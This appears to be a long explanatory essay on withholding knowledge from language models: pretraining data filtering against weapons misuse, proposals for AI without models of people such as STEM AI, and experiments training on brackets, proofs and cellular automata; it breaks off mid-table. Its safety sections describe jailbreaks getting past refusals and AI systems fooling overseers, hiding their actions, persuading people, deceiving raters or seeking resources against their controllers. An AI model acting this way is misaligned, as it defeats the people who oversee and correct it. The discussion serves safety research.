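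To use that store, however, the model must first state the core question it is stuck on. Lenat and Feigenbaum had made the general point that every task requires some minimum of knowledge just to formulate it.

Teachers have had the same argument about children. Hirsch (2000), in *‘You Can Always Look It Up’ ... or Can You?*, describes pupils who looked up unfamiliar words in a dictionary and then wrote sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup". Hirsch reports that experts learn more than novices from looking something up, even though novices have more to learn. One reason is that people can take in only three or four new items at a time, which is not a problem for a model with a long prompt. Another reason does apply to models. An encyclopedia entry on planets mentions asteroids and the solar system, and a reader who doesn't know what those are needs more entries, which contain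 unfamiliar terms of their own.

*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this on language models. Some search systems ask a model to write an imaginary version of the document they need, then look for real documents that resemble it. In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote the imaginary documents, and the system searched Wikipedia for evidence for or against claims. The top five results included 40% of the evidence the search should have found when the imaginary document already contained that evidence, and 23% when it didn't. The second figure is worse than the 27% that a plain search found across all claims. The gap between 40% and 23% probably overstates the value of prior knowledge, since claims the model knows nothing about are likely to be obscure and hard to search for anyway.

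Even a perfect search engine would not solve the calculator problem, because people don't look up a number that seems fine to them. Developers could have a model check everything, with extra computation, but a lot of background knowledge is too basic to look up sentence by sentence. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a writer can assume readers know several hundred thousand to a few million things. Retrieval works best for specialist details in a field that the model already understands well enough to ask about, and it is a poor substitute for common sense. But even Lenat and Feigenbaum did not think that competence required everything that everyone knows, and they guessed that a system could get by with 20 to 50% of it.

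## Arguments for and against making models safe by withholding knowledge

If Lenat and Feigenbaum are right, leaving knowledge out of a model makes it less competent. Some safety researchers want to leave some out anyway. Many of them worry that a model may give users instructions for making a weapon. Others worry that the model itself may deceive people, and think this would be harder for a model with little knowledge of them.

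### Keeping dangerous subjects out

A model pretrained on web text learns some of the biology and chemistry needed to make weapons. Developers usually address this by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge stays in the weights, as O'Brien points out in a summary of his work with Casper and others. A user may reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusals, and anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

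Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trace the problem to pretraining, which gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately. Later training mostly brings out capabilities the model already has, so it is poorly suited to removing them. Even "unlearning" methods, which train a finished model to forget a subject, tend to fail after a little more fine-tuning on that subject. A company that keeps its weights private can also run separate programs that screen requests and answers, but people have found ways around those too that require few resources.

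A model that never learned about a dangerous subject has no knowledge of it to reveal. The research group EleutherAI argues that such a model would probably be of little use to an attacker even if all its refusals failed. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case.

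Developers of biological models already try to make them safer by leaving some data out of training, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

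One objection to withholding knowledge is that a model can look up what it never learned, or read it in the prompt. The developer then needs another safeguard to keep the model from using that information, and a safeguard that can do this would presumably also work on a model that learned the subject in training. This objection is serious for a company that controls access to its model, but it matters less for open weights, where other safeguards are easy to remove and the missing knowledge may be the only one left.

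How much a model gains from reading also depends on whether competence requires knowledge. If Hirsch is right that novices gain less than experts from looking things up, a model without any virology should struggle to use a virology paper. Filtering would then be more effective, but his view also implies that it would do more harm to the model's general competence. A very capable model might still work out the missing knowledge from general principles, as human scientists once did, though they also needed laboratories.

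Another objection is that dangerous knowledge is often useful. Vaccine researchers need much of the same virology as someone who wants to cause an epidemic. Developers could respond by producing two models. They could train a base model on filtered text, release it to the public, and train a copy further on the missing material for registered biologists. Alternatively, they could try to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and delete those parameters from the public version. Both methods require someone to decide who counts as a legitimate biologist.

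Some researchers would rather keep the knowledge and control when the model uses it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training the model to predict dangerous answers when a special token is present. The developer never gives that token to the public, and without it the model refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusals depend on guessing what the user intends. A question about a virus may be harmless to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in detail. The paper therefore proposes judging the answer instead, so that the model gives the safe part and omits the rest. Both methods may suit a company that keeps its weights private, but they leave the knowledge in the weights, so they don't address the argument about open models.

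Another objection is that a model must understand a danger to avoid it. A model trained without any information about a poison can't warn a user who is about to make it by mixing cleaning products. The objection is weaker for refusals, since a model may only need to recognise that a question is about a subject it should avoid.

### Thoughts on Human Models

The second reason for withholding knowledge applies even when no user is malicious. In the 2019 essay "Thoughts on Human Models", Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked whether developers of very capable AI should avoid systems that model people at all. They use *human model* to mean a system's representation of how people judge things, such as an accurate prediction of which plans people would approve. Most safety proposals rely on such models because people find it hard to write down what they want, and researchers hope that a system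 can learn it from people's choices and ratings.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly that people approve of things they wouldn't want if they understood them better. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system. An AI that knows only about trains and passenger numbers will produce a plan that looks good mainly because it is good, but one that also knows what impresses the planners may produce a plan that only looks good. This is overfitting to human approval, much as a student who studies past exams instead of the material gets a score that no longer reflects what they know.

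It also spoils the audit. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one design in ten is sound, and that the planners approve every sound design and a tenth of the unsound ones. The probability that an approved design is sound is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%

If the AI has learned to please the planners, so that nine in ten of its unsound designs get through, the probability becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%

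Planners' approval of an AI's design is strong evidence that the design is sound if the AI knows nothing about people, but almost worthless if the AI has a model of them, because the planners' tastes then influence both the design and their verdict on it. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that withholding knowledge of people doesn't solve this problem completely. If engineers keep adjusting the AI until the planners are satisfied, they also select for designs that fool the planners. But that selection happens once per version, while an AI with a human model can test thousands of ideas against it before showing anyone the result.

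They also think that knowledge of people makes developers' mistakes more dangerous. An AI with the wrong goal might do terrible damage while trying to solve puzzles, but an AI that pursued the opposite of human preferences would aim at what people least want. This happened on a small scale when OpenAI was fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until training had finished.

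A faulty system that understands psychology would be better at hiding what it is doing and at persuading people. If a system cares about what people actually value, an outsider could extort it by threatening those things. The risk of extortion applies to any agent with goals, even if its developers have made no mistakes.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other two reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might have experiences, so running it carelessly could cause suffering, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And since people pursue goals, a system that learns to predict people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds little risk.

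"Thoughts on Human Models" describes modelling people as "very close" to manipulating them. Garrabrant later explained that "close" referred to how hard it is for an observer to tell the two apart. The programs themselves can differ greatly, since a police program that predicts which crimes detectives will solve is nowhere near one that plans the perfect crime. Researchers who look inside a network may eventually be able to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but distinguishing honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones would be much harder. Observers would therefore have a better chance of detecting violations of a ban on all modelling of people than of a ban on manipulation alone.

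Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a similar idea, an AI that understands materials and technology but can model minds only in crude ways its designers have approved. The name alludes to psychologists who avoided discussing what happens inside the head. According to the article, most other safety problems would remain, including how to make such a system accept correction.

None of these authors had a training method ready, but Kumar and Garrabrant guessed that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human writing. The structure hypothesis is relevant to their argument because, if procedural data can produce general competence, developers might be able to get that competence without the human models.

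### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger outlined a system based on this idea, called *STEM AI*, in a 2020 survey of eleven proposals for safe advanced AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while using transparency tools (methods for examining what a network computes) to check that its computations concerned only those problems.

Hubinger hoped that such a system would be much less able to trick people, because it would have no detailed model of them. It also would not have learned to imitate goal-directed beings by predicting them. It might still do a great deal of good, for instance by helping to cure diseases through research on protein folding.

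The survey also lists weaknesses of this approach. A system that became extremely good at solving the problems it was given might still acquire goals that conflict with human ones, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. It might also build another system that did think about the outside world. It couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. In the worst case, it would make powerful technology easier to build without making it safer.

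### Objections to systems that don't know people

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, debated the subject with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah's main objection is that avoiding human models rules out close human oversight. A system learns little about people if they judge only its results, such as whether a proof is valid, but if they also judge how it reasons, it learns what they consider good reasoning. Yet feedback on reasoning is one of the main ways to keep a system from reasoning in strange or dangerous ways. Without it, the system's way of reasoning would have to emerge from something like evolution, and nobody could be sure what the result would be.

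Shah had begun the debate less worried. He thought the task mostly determines how much a system learns about people, since physics requires little knowledge of them and marketing requires a lot. Garrabrant pointed out that oversight teaches a system something about people whatever its task is, and Shah agreed. Using numbers he admitted were made up, Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply a physics system's knowledge of people by ten but add only 1% to a marketing system's.

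Developers may have to choose between a system that people oversee closely and one built without knowledge of people. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which is safer. He argued that the two approaches carry different kinds of danger, which is a reason to study both, and that researchers had neglected the one without human models. Shah thought oversight was far more likely to work. They disagreed mainly about how well people would be able to understand a system's reasoning, and neither had much evidence about that.

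Training data that never mentions overseers would still contain traces of people. A mathematics textbook, for example, has word problems about trains and shopping, notation that suits human eyes, and a choice of topics that shows what people find interesting or difficult. Developers could remove the word problems, but a model could still infer something about whoever designed the remaining puzzles. Supporters can reply that they don't need perfect ignorance, since a system that infers that its makers have poor short-term memory is still far from being able to lie to them convincingly. Procedurally generated data would reveal less about people than edited textbooks, since nobody writes the individual examples, though a person still chooses the rules.

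A model kept ignorant in this way may not stay ignorant once it interacts with the world. Shah found STEM AI reassuring for systems somewhat smarter than people. He was much more frightened of vastly smarter systems, which might seek resources, find that people control them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. He saw it as a way to get technology that would make the next step safer, and gave brain scanning as a deliberately rough example.

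In a comment on the original essay, Shah argued that avoiding human models must greatly reduce a system's performance. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours a system has to choose from, so ten bits pick out one behaviour in 1,024 and twenty bits pick out one in about a million. A useful assistant needs a great many bits, which amount to a lot of information about people.

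This argument is strongest for tasks whose goal is hard to state. A rocket design is good only if the rocket works once people have built it, and a cancer treatment has to leave the patient alive and reasonably well. Whether research is good depends partly on what other researchers will find useful. The argument is weaker when the goal is easy to specify. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did important scientific work without any data on human psychology. STEM AI therefore looks more plausible for mathematics and well-defined prediction problems than for science as a whole.

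Finally, developers have already trained current language models on internet text, including psychology, propaganda and love letters, so adding a rule cannot turn these models into STEM AI. This is not an objection to the proposal, which is for a new system with different training data, but it shows how far the industry is from trying it. A developer who did try would compete with general models that can also talk to customers. Kumar and Garrabrant's case therefore depends on a system with limited knowledge being useful enough that someone builds it, or on governments and companies agreeing to hold back the alternatives.

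### Three different goals

These proposals have different goals, and each goal requires developers to leave out different data, but people often discuss them all as ways of making a model "know less".

| Goal | What it is meant to prevent | What developers would leave out | What they could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous facts or methods | A user getting help with a weapon | Specialist text on a few subjects | Novels, psychology, most of science |
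| No model of people | The system manipulating its users or overseers | Nearly everything that people have written, especially about each other | Procedural data, proofs, molecular structures |
| Few dispositions | The system tending to deceive, flatter or resist correction | Text that displays or encourages the behaviour | Most factual text |

Success at one goal can work against another. A STEM AI that excelled at molecular biology would have the knowledge that people worried about misuse want to withhold. Similarly, the genomes used to train Evo 2 contain no account of human behaviour, but its developers still saw a reason to remove some viruses. A chatbot trained without any virology would still have learned enough from fiction and psychology to manipulate people.

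Dispositions are the hardest thing to trace to particular training data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering suits scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't need precise knowledge, so removing obvious examples may not prevent it. Flattery appears in novels, job applications and restaurant reviews, and a filter that caught all of it would remove a large part of human writing.

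Knowing about a behaviour also differs from being inclined to it. A detective knows a lot about fraud, and a model needs some idea of lying to recognise a lie. A filter that removed every discussion of deception could leave a model just as ready to deceive but worse at noticing when others do. Some researchers target only text about AI systems that misbehave, because a model might take it as a description of itself. Human writing also contains examples of honesty and kindness, so a model trained without it would have to get its good dispositions from somewhere else.

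### Where the sides disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much useful biology a society should give up to make an attack less likely. Much of it concerns questions that experiments can address:

- What does abstract data teach? If it produces a general ability to reason, developers could build much of a model's competence before it reads anything about people or pathogens. If it teaches only a few narrow skills, they will need human text for most of what they want.
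- Does a network store knowledge apart from competence? Confining a dangerous subject to parameters that developers can delete works only if the model doesn't need those parameters for other things.
- What does removal cost? O'Brien and colleagues expect that developers can take out a small, precise subject without much damage. The knowledge principle suggests that neighbouring subjects will suffer, and that a model without common sense about people will be bad at a great many tasks.
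- Does the ignorance last? An attacker can fine-tune a model on the missing subject or put it in the prompt, and a capable system may work some of it out. Filtering is worth much more if this takes months of expert work than if it takes an afternoon.
- Where do dispositions come from? If models copy them from text, changing the text should change them. But a system that earns rewards for human approval could learn to deceive its raters even if nothing in its pretraining data showed it how, and then no filter on that data would be enough.

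## Which formal languages help a model learn human language

Researchers have mostly used brackets to study what abstract data teaches a model. Matching brackets resembles making a verb agree with a distant subject, so a model that has learned to match brackets might need less text to learn grammar.

### Music, code and brackets

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) tested this idea on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. They trained each network on one kind of data, such as piano music or Java code without its comments. Then they froze everything except the word vectors, which they trained on Spanish text. Whatever the network did to connect one Spanish word with another was therefore learned from the earlier data.

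| Data the network learned from | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words | 493 to 514 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
| Crossing brackets | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Eleven other human languages | 61 to 118 |
| Spanish | 52 |

The brackets were numbers, and each number opened a pair the first time it appeared and closed it the second time. In the nested version, pairs could sit inside one another but not cross. In the crossing version, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky wrote each number twice, at a distance typical of grammatically linked words in Spanish. Writing every number twice instead of once cut the perplexity from 493 to 170. To their surprise, nesting made no further difference. Every human language did better than code, even Turkish and Japanese, whose grammar is very different from that of Spanish.

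A follow-up, *Injecting structural hints* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023), switched to small transformers and let all the weights change during later training on English, Japanese or Basque. This time crossing brackets helped more than nested ones in all three languages. Allowing just 1% of the brackets in a nested dataset to cross lowered perplexity by 5 points on average, and allowing 10% lowered it by 9. Perplexity was the only measure, so the results don't show which parts of language became easier.

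Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, found instead that nested pairs helped more. They argued that the 2020 experiment had missed this because its opening and closing brackets were the same token, whereas grammatically linked words, such as "I" and "am", usually differ. That can't explain the whole disagreement, since the 2023 experiment also had separate opening and closing tokens. Ri and Tsuruoka also used smaller networks and froze them before the test on English, which may contribute to the difference. They suggest that the network carries over a fairly simple skill, interpreting a token by its neighbours at particular positions. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, found that artificial data with longer-range links between tokens led to better results on English tests.

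These were all small experiments, and larger ones followed. The most influential is the 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, who also tried to predict which formal languages would help.

### Nested, crossing and copied strings

Hu and colleagues compared four formal languages. Three are *Dyck languages* or close relatives of them. A Dyck language is a set of strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket.

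| Language | Example | Place in the Chomsky hierarchy | Can a model handle it at any length by counting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck: one type of bracket | `((()))` | Context-free | Yes |
| k-Dyck: several types, nested | `([{}])` | Context-free | No |
| k-Shuffle Dyck: several types, which may cross | `([{])}` | Context-sensitive | Yes |
| ww: a string followed by its copy | `123123` | Context-sensitive | No |

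The *Chomsky hierarchy*, which Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1950s, ranks formal languages by the memory needed to process them. A regular language, such as strings in which two letters alternate, needs only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language, such as strings of nested brackets, needs a stack, because the most recently opened bracket must close first. Most English grammar fits this level. For example, in "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired", each inner clause finishes before the outer one resumes. A context-sensitive language can also have links that cross, like those between nouns and verbs in some Swiss German sentences.

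This ranking is a poor guide to what is difficult for transformers. Suppose someone reads the start of a string, which consists of 1,000 opening brackets of 64 types, and must write a note that lets someone else check the rest. If the brackets have to nest, the note must list all 1,000 in order, which takes 6,000 bits. If they may cross, the note needs only the number of open brackets of each type, which takes at most 640 bits. For a million brackets, the nested note grows to 6 million bits and the crossing note to about 1,300. So although crossing brackets rank higher in Chomsky's hierarchy, a machine that is good at counting can process them more easily.

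Transformers are good at counting. Theorists have defined a small programming language, C-RASP, whose programs work mainly by counting, and proved that a transformer can run any of them. If a C-RASP program can recognise a formal language, transformers trained on short strings of that language tend to handle longer ones too. No such program exists for nested brackets of several types or for copied strings. A transformer may still learn to handle these up to a certain length, but it is less likely to learn a rule that works at every length.

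Hu and colleagues therefore hypothesised that a formal language helps only if it is hierarchical, like human language, and a C-RASP program can recognise it. 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions, while ww meets neither.

### How much text the brackets replaced

The main experiment used models with 160 million parameters. After a short first phase on one of the formal languages, each model trained for 10,000 steps on C4, a corpus of web text. Hu and colleagues tried several lengths for the first phase and reported the best one for each language. For the control datasets, the first phase was always 500 steps.

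| Data in the first phase | Final loss on web text | Text steps that each first-phase step replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No first phase | 3.780 | – |
| k-Shuffle Dyck (crossing brackets) | 3.741 | 7.2 |
| k-Dyck (nested brackets) | 3.743 | 3.6 |
| More web text | 3.754 | 6.7 |
| 1-Dyck (one type of bracket) | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| ww (copied strings) | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 | −6.0 |
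| Random zeros and ones | 3.810 | −6.6 |

The right-hand column gives the marginal rate of substitution, which is the number of text steps saved divided by the number of first-phase steps. In the real runs, crossing brackets came close to the earlier hypothetical example, where the rate was 8 and the total saving was 35%. Each bracket step saved 7.2 text steps, so 500 bracket steps saved about 3,600 text steps. After counting the bracket steps, the net saving was 31% of the total.

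These rates hold only for a short first phase. Crossing brackets worked best at 500 steps and nested brackets at about 1,000. Final loss fell up to those points and rose beyond them, so the factor of seven doesn't imply that enough brackets could replace the whole corpus.

The theory also has trouble explaining the control with more web text. Five hundred steps of that text replaced about 3,300 steps of the same text, though they can't contain as much information. Some of the gain probably came from training in two phases, since the learning rate started low and rose in each. That can't be the only cause, because training on random strings used the same two phases and made the model worse. But crossing brackets beat the extra text by only 0.013 in loss, which is about as much as the results varied from run to run.

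Hu and colleagues also tested whether the bracket rule itself mattered or only the frequencies of the symbols. They generated strings that did not follow the rule but matched how often single brackets, pairs or triples appeared in the real data. All of these helped less than real crossing brackets. Strings that matched triples helped the most, followed by those that matched pairs and then single brackets.

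The results only partly supported the hypothesis. Copied strings failed, as predicted. But nested brackets of several types, which fall outside C-RASP, ended with almost the same loss as crossing brackets and did better than 1-Dyck, which meets both conditions. The main advantage of crossing brackets was that they worked in half the time.

Hu and colleagues then trained a billion-parameter model on 1.63 billion tokens of text. A model first trained on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33% fewer. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at this size in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* and found that crossing brackets reduced the tokens needed by an average of 29% over three runs. They found no consistent gain from 1-Dyck.

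Mita and colleagues also designed a language based on Chomsky's later theory of grammar. Its strings describe the structure of a sentence without using words, including phrases inside phrases, agreement between verbs and subjects, and the movement of question words to the front. It also saved 29%. A simplified version, in which labels beside each bracket show which other bracket it belongs to, saved 31%. No C-RASP program can recognise the simplified version, so being recognisable by one does not seem necessary. Mita and colleagues think it matters more that the model can easily find the matching bracket.

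### Grammar or looking back

Hu and colleagues also used BLiMP, because a lower loss doesn't show that a model has better grammar. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, the model passes one item if it gives a higher probability to "Only Bill would ever complain" than to "Even Bill would ever complain". Another test, verbatim retrieval, is based on a story in which someone writes down a list of words, such as "window, door, roof", and later rereads it. A model that can use the first appearance of the list can easily predict the words when the list appears again.

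Training on crossing brackets raised the BLiMP score from 71.0% to 71.8%. Copied strings also raised it, to 71.4%, and random strings to 71.2%, although both made the model worse at predicting text. Brackets lowered the retrieval loss from 3.39 to 3.30, a drop much larger than the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues concluded that brackets give a model a bias towards the structure of human language, and found that the model kept using attention heads it had formed on brackets. But their scores fit at least as well with the narrower explanation that brackets teach a model to retrieve information from earlier in the text.

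In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained models of three smaller sizes on each of four text corpora, usually for 21 billion tokens, with and without first training for 500 steps on crossing brackets. In 9 of the 12 combinations of size and corpus, brackets raised the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense by at least 0.6 percentage points. Spending the 500 steps on ordinary text instead made little difference this time, so the two-phase schedule can't explain the gain.

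Retrieval improved in all 12 combinations, and in 7 of them the gain was larger than the fluctuations during training. BLiMP scores improved by more than the fluctuations in only one combination. The largest gains on the ten tests were on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only from the whole passage. Cellular automata, which have no nested structure, helped almost as much as brackets. A task that only required noticing whether a token had appeared before lowered the average by 7 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful tasks are those in which a model has to find one particular earlier position.

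Copied strings are a problem for this account. To complete `123123`, a model has to look back at a particular position for every token in the second half. In Hu and colleagues' runs, training on copied strings improved retrieval but left the model slightly worse at predicting text. The random first half of each string may have been harmful in itself. Practice at looking back doesn't seem to be sufficient, though it may be necessary.

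The gains lasted in longer runs. With 3 billion parameters and a corpus of mostly web text, the model that started on brackets averaged 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the model without brackets averaged 62.0% after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the web text from the same corpus and trained only on code and mathematics, the gain from brackets fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. The ten tests are in ordinary English, so a model trained on hardly any may have had little chance to show an improvement.

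In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about grammar with small models and different data. They first trained models on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata, protein sequences or random numbers, then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Piano music lowered the loss as much as the artificial grammars did, even though the grammars' rules were taken from real English sentences. With the best of the first-phase datasets, a model needed about 60% of the usual number of tokens to reach the same loss, counting the tokens from both phases.

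None of this reliably improved the models' scores on language tests. Veitsman and colleagues expected gains at least on questions about syntax, but no kind of data raised those scores by more than two points. Training first on English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any of the abstract data did, and it also raised the test scores. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, training on brackets had helped slightly more than training on extra text, but only over 500 steps. A model probably learns what it can from brackets quite quickly, while more text keeps helping.

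Veitsman and colleagues also measured how far the attention weights moved during the training on text. The less they moved, the lower the loss, with a correlation of 0.96 across the different kinds of starting data. This suggests that training on music and artificial grammars gives some of the network's weights roughly the values that training on text would have given them. Even random numbers helped a little in this study, contrary to what Hu and colleagues found, so part of the benefit may come just from better-scaled starting weights.

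The evidence that formal languages teach grammar is therefore weak. They do make text easier to learn, most likely because they train a model to look back for the token it needs, but the model still has to learn the details of English from English text. Looking back for a token is an abstract operation in the terms of the earlier table. Subject-verb agreement requires it, and so does remembering who is speaking in a novel.

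### Proofs as training data

Matching brackets is much simpler than most of what people do with language. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) wanted abstract data that was more demanding for a model, so *Logic Before Language* uses logical proofs. In a proof, the same symbol has to keep its meaning over many lines, and each line has to follow from earlier ones.

They began with 247 rules of inference, from everyday ones ("if P then Q" and "P" give "Q") to rules about "all" and "some". To make a proof, their program picks a conclusion and works backwards. Suppose the conclusion is "Q or P". One rule derives it from three statements: "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". The program can then replace any of these with statements that imply it, and so on, up to ten times. The statements left unproved at the end become the premises.

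Reversing the result gives a proof from the premises to the conclusion. The program also makes five copies of each proof with the symbols renamed, so the model can't rely on particular letters. Each line then becomes a separate exercise in which the model is given the premises, the conclusion and the lines so far, and predicts the next line. The loss is computed only on that line.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of these exercises, reset its token embeddings, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained one model on text alone, one on brackets before text, and one on simple algorithms, such as sorting, before text.

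| First phase | Final perplexity on text | Average score on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Simple algorithms | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Logical proofs | 11.07 | 87.4% |

The 17 tasks included manipulating strings, changing the forms of words, answering questions about a passage, and combinations of these. The model that started with proofs needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach 80% on them than the model trained on text alone. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, all four models levelled off at around 80% early in training and stayed close together, and the one that started with brackets was very slightly ahead. If proofs taught the model something that brackets did not, it did not show up in perplexity or BLiMP scores.

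The choice of these 17 tasks may make proofs look better than they are. From a longer list, Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a first phase had reached 80%. This excludes any task that only the model trained just on text had mastered. They also ran each full-length experiment only once, so it is unclear how much of the seven-point lead over brackets would remain if the experiments were repeated.

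Cheng and colleagues then pruned the models, setting some of the weights to zero to reduce the computation a network needs. With a third of its weights removed, the model that started with proofs still did as well on the tasks as the complete model trained on text alone. This was partly because it started with a higher score, but it also lost a smaller share of that score. With 40% of the weights removed, it lost 14% of its accuracy, compared with 22% for the model that started with brackets, 25% for the one trained on text alone and 32% for the one that started with simple algorithms. They connect this with another finding, that the model's internal activity varied along fewer independent directions. They suggest that the network organised its computation more compactly, though they did not show that this caused the resistance to pruning.

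Writing the next line of a proof is the closest any of this data comes to reasoning, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether their model reasoned better in English. They leave that question, and whether the advantage survives fine-tuning, for later work. Most of the other experiments measured loss, grammar or retrieval.

The tests used by Yamaguchi and colleagues come somewhat closer, but they measure reasoning and knowledge together. At 3 billion parameters, training on brackets raised scores on science questions by 1.3 points on average, even though brackets contain no science. Either the model had learned more facts from the same text, or it had become better at using clues in the question. A developer who wants competence without knowledge would need to know which, because they would not want a model that learns facts faster.

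## How much automata and simple algorithms can teach

All the strings in a bracket dataset follow the same rule, so a model can learn the rule once and apply it everywhere. With cellular automata, each sequence can have its own rule, which makes the exercise harder. Lee and colleagues used such data to test their proposal that text is useful for its structure rather than its meaning.

### A new rule for every sequence

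Conway's Game of Life has one fixed rule, and its cells are either on or off. Lee and colleagues use a 12-by-12 grid whose cells each have one of ten states, and their rule is a small, untrained neural network. The network takes the states of a cell and its eight neighbours and outputs that cell's next state. For each sequence, a program draws new random weights for the network, fills the grid at random, and applies the same network to every cell at every step.

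A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input, so the program cuts each grid into 36 patches of 2 by 2 cells. With ten possible states per cell, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible patches, and each is a token. The program writes out the patches row by row, one grid after another, with markers where each grid starts and ends. A sequence of 2,048 tokens covers about 54 grids.

Many random rules produce dull sequences. Some freeze the grid after a few steps, so a model could predict the rest by copying. To remove these sequences, Lee and colleagues compress each one with gzip, a common file-compression program that replaces a repeated stretch with a pointer to its earlier appearance. They keep a sequence only if the compressed version is more than half the original size. This is a rough measure of complexity, since gzip detects literal repeats but can't identify the rule that produced them.

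Suppose the model has to predict a patch in the twentieth grid. The new states of its four cells depend on a block of 4 by 4 cells in the nineteenth grid, which overlaps nine patches. The model therefore has to find nine particular tokens and apply the rule to them. It has never seen the rule before, but the first 19 grids contain 18 × 144 = 2,592 examples of a cell, its neighbours and what the cell became. An ideal predictor would use them to weigh all the possible rules:

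p(next grid | grids so far) = Σ p(rule | grids so far) × p(next grid | rule, last grid)

At first, many rules fit and the prediction is vague. Each new grid makes some of them less likely, and the prediction becomes more precise. Nine cells with ten states can form a billion different neighbourhoods, and most will never have appeared, so the model can't rely on a list of past cases and has to generalise from them. A chatbot does something similar when a user gives three examples of an invented task and asks for a fourth.

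### Better predictions of text, code and mathematics

Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million automata tokens, which an ordinary processor can generate in minutes. They then replaced the layers that handle token input and output and trained the models on human-written data. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, the final perplexities were:

| Data in the first phase | Web text | Code | Mathematics |
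|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| Web text | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 | 1.89 | 8.16 |

Training on automata data lowered perplexity by 4 to 6% in all three columns. The largest model, which had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, improved by 6%. It reached the final perplexity of standard training 1.6 times faster, counting the automata tokens. Lee and colleagues give "up to 6%" as their headline figure, but they also report 8.6% for their best model with 400 million parameters.

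Lee and colleagues also gave text an advantage by using 1.6 billion tokens in the first phase, about ten times the amount of automata data, and by keeping the token embeddings. The model that started with automata still finished with 5% lower perplexity. Besides their argument about hidden rules, they suggest that text is very repetitive, so each extra token adds less variety than a token of automata data.

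Extra text helped surprisingly little, though. One possible reason is that, between the two phases, the training algorithm discards its running record of recent changes to the weights. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that this reset makes the final loss worse when both phases consist of text. The comparison therefore shows that automata are better than text as a separate warm-up, but text may do better without the break.

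### Small gains on reasoning tests

Lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning, so Lee and colleagues gave the 1.6-billion-parameter models three main tests. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, HumanEval contains tasks that require writing short Python functions, and BigBench-Lite mixes logic and language puzzles. The models had several attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right.

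| Test | Attempts | No first phase | Automata first | Educational text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| GSM8K | 32 | 36.6% | 37.9% | 35.5% |
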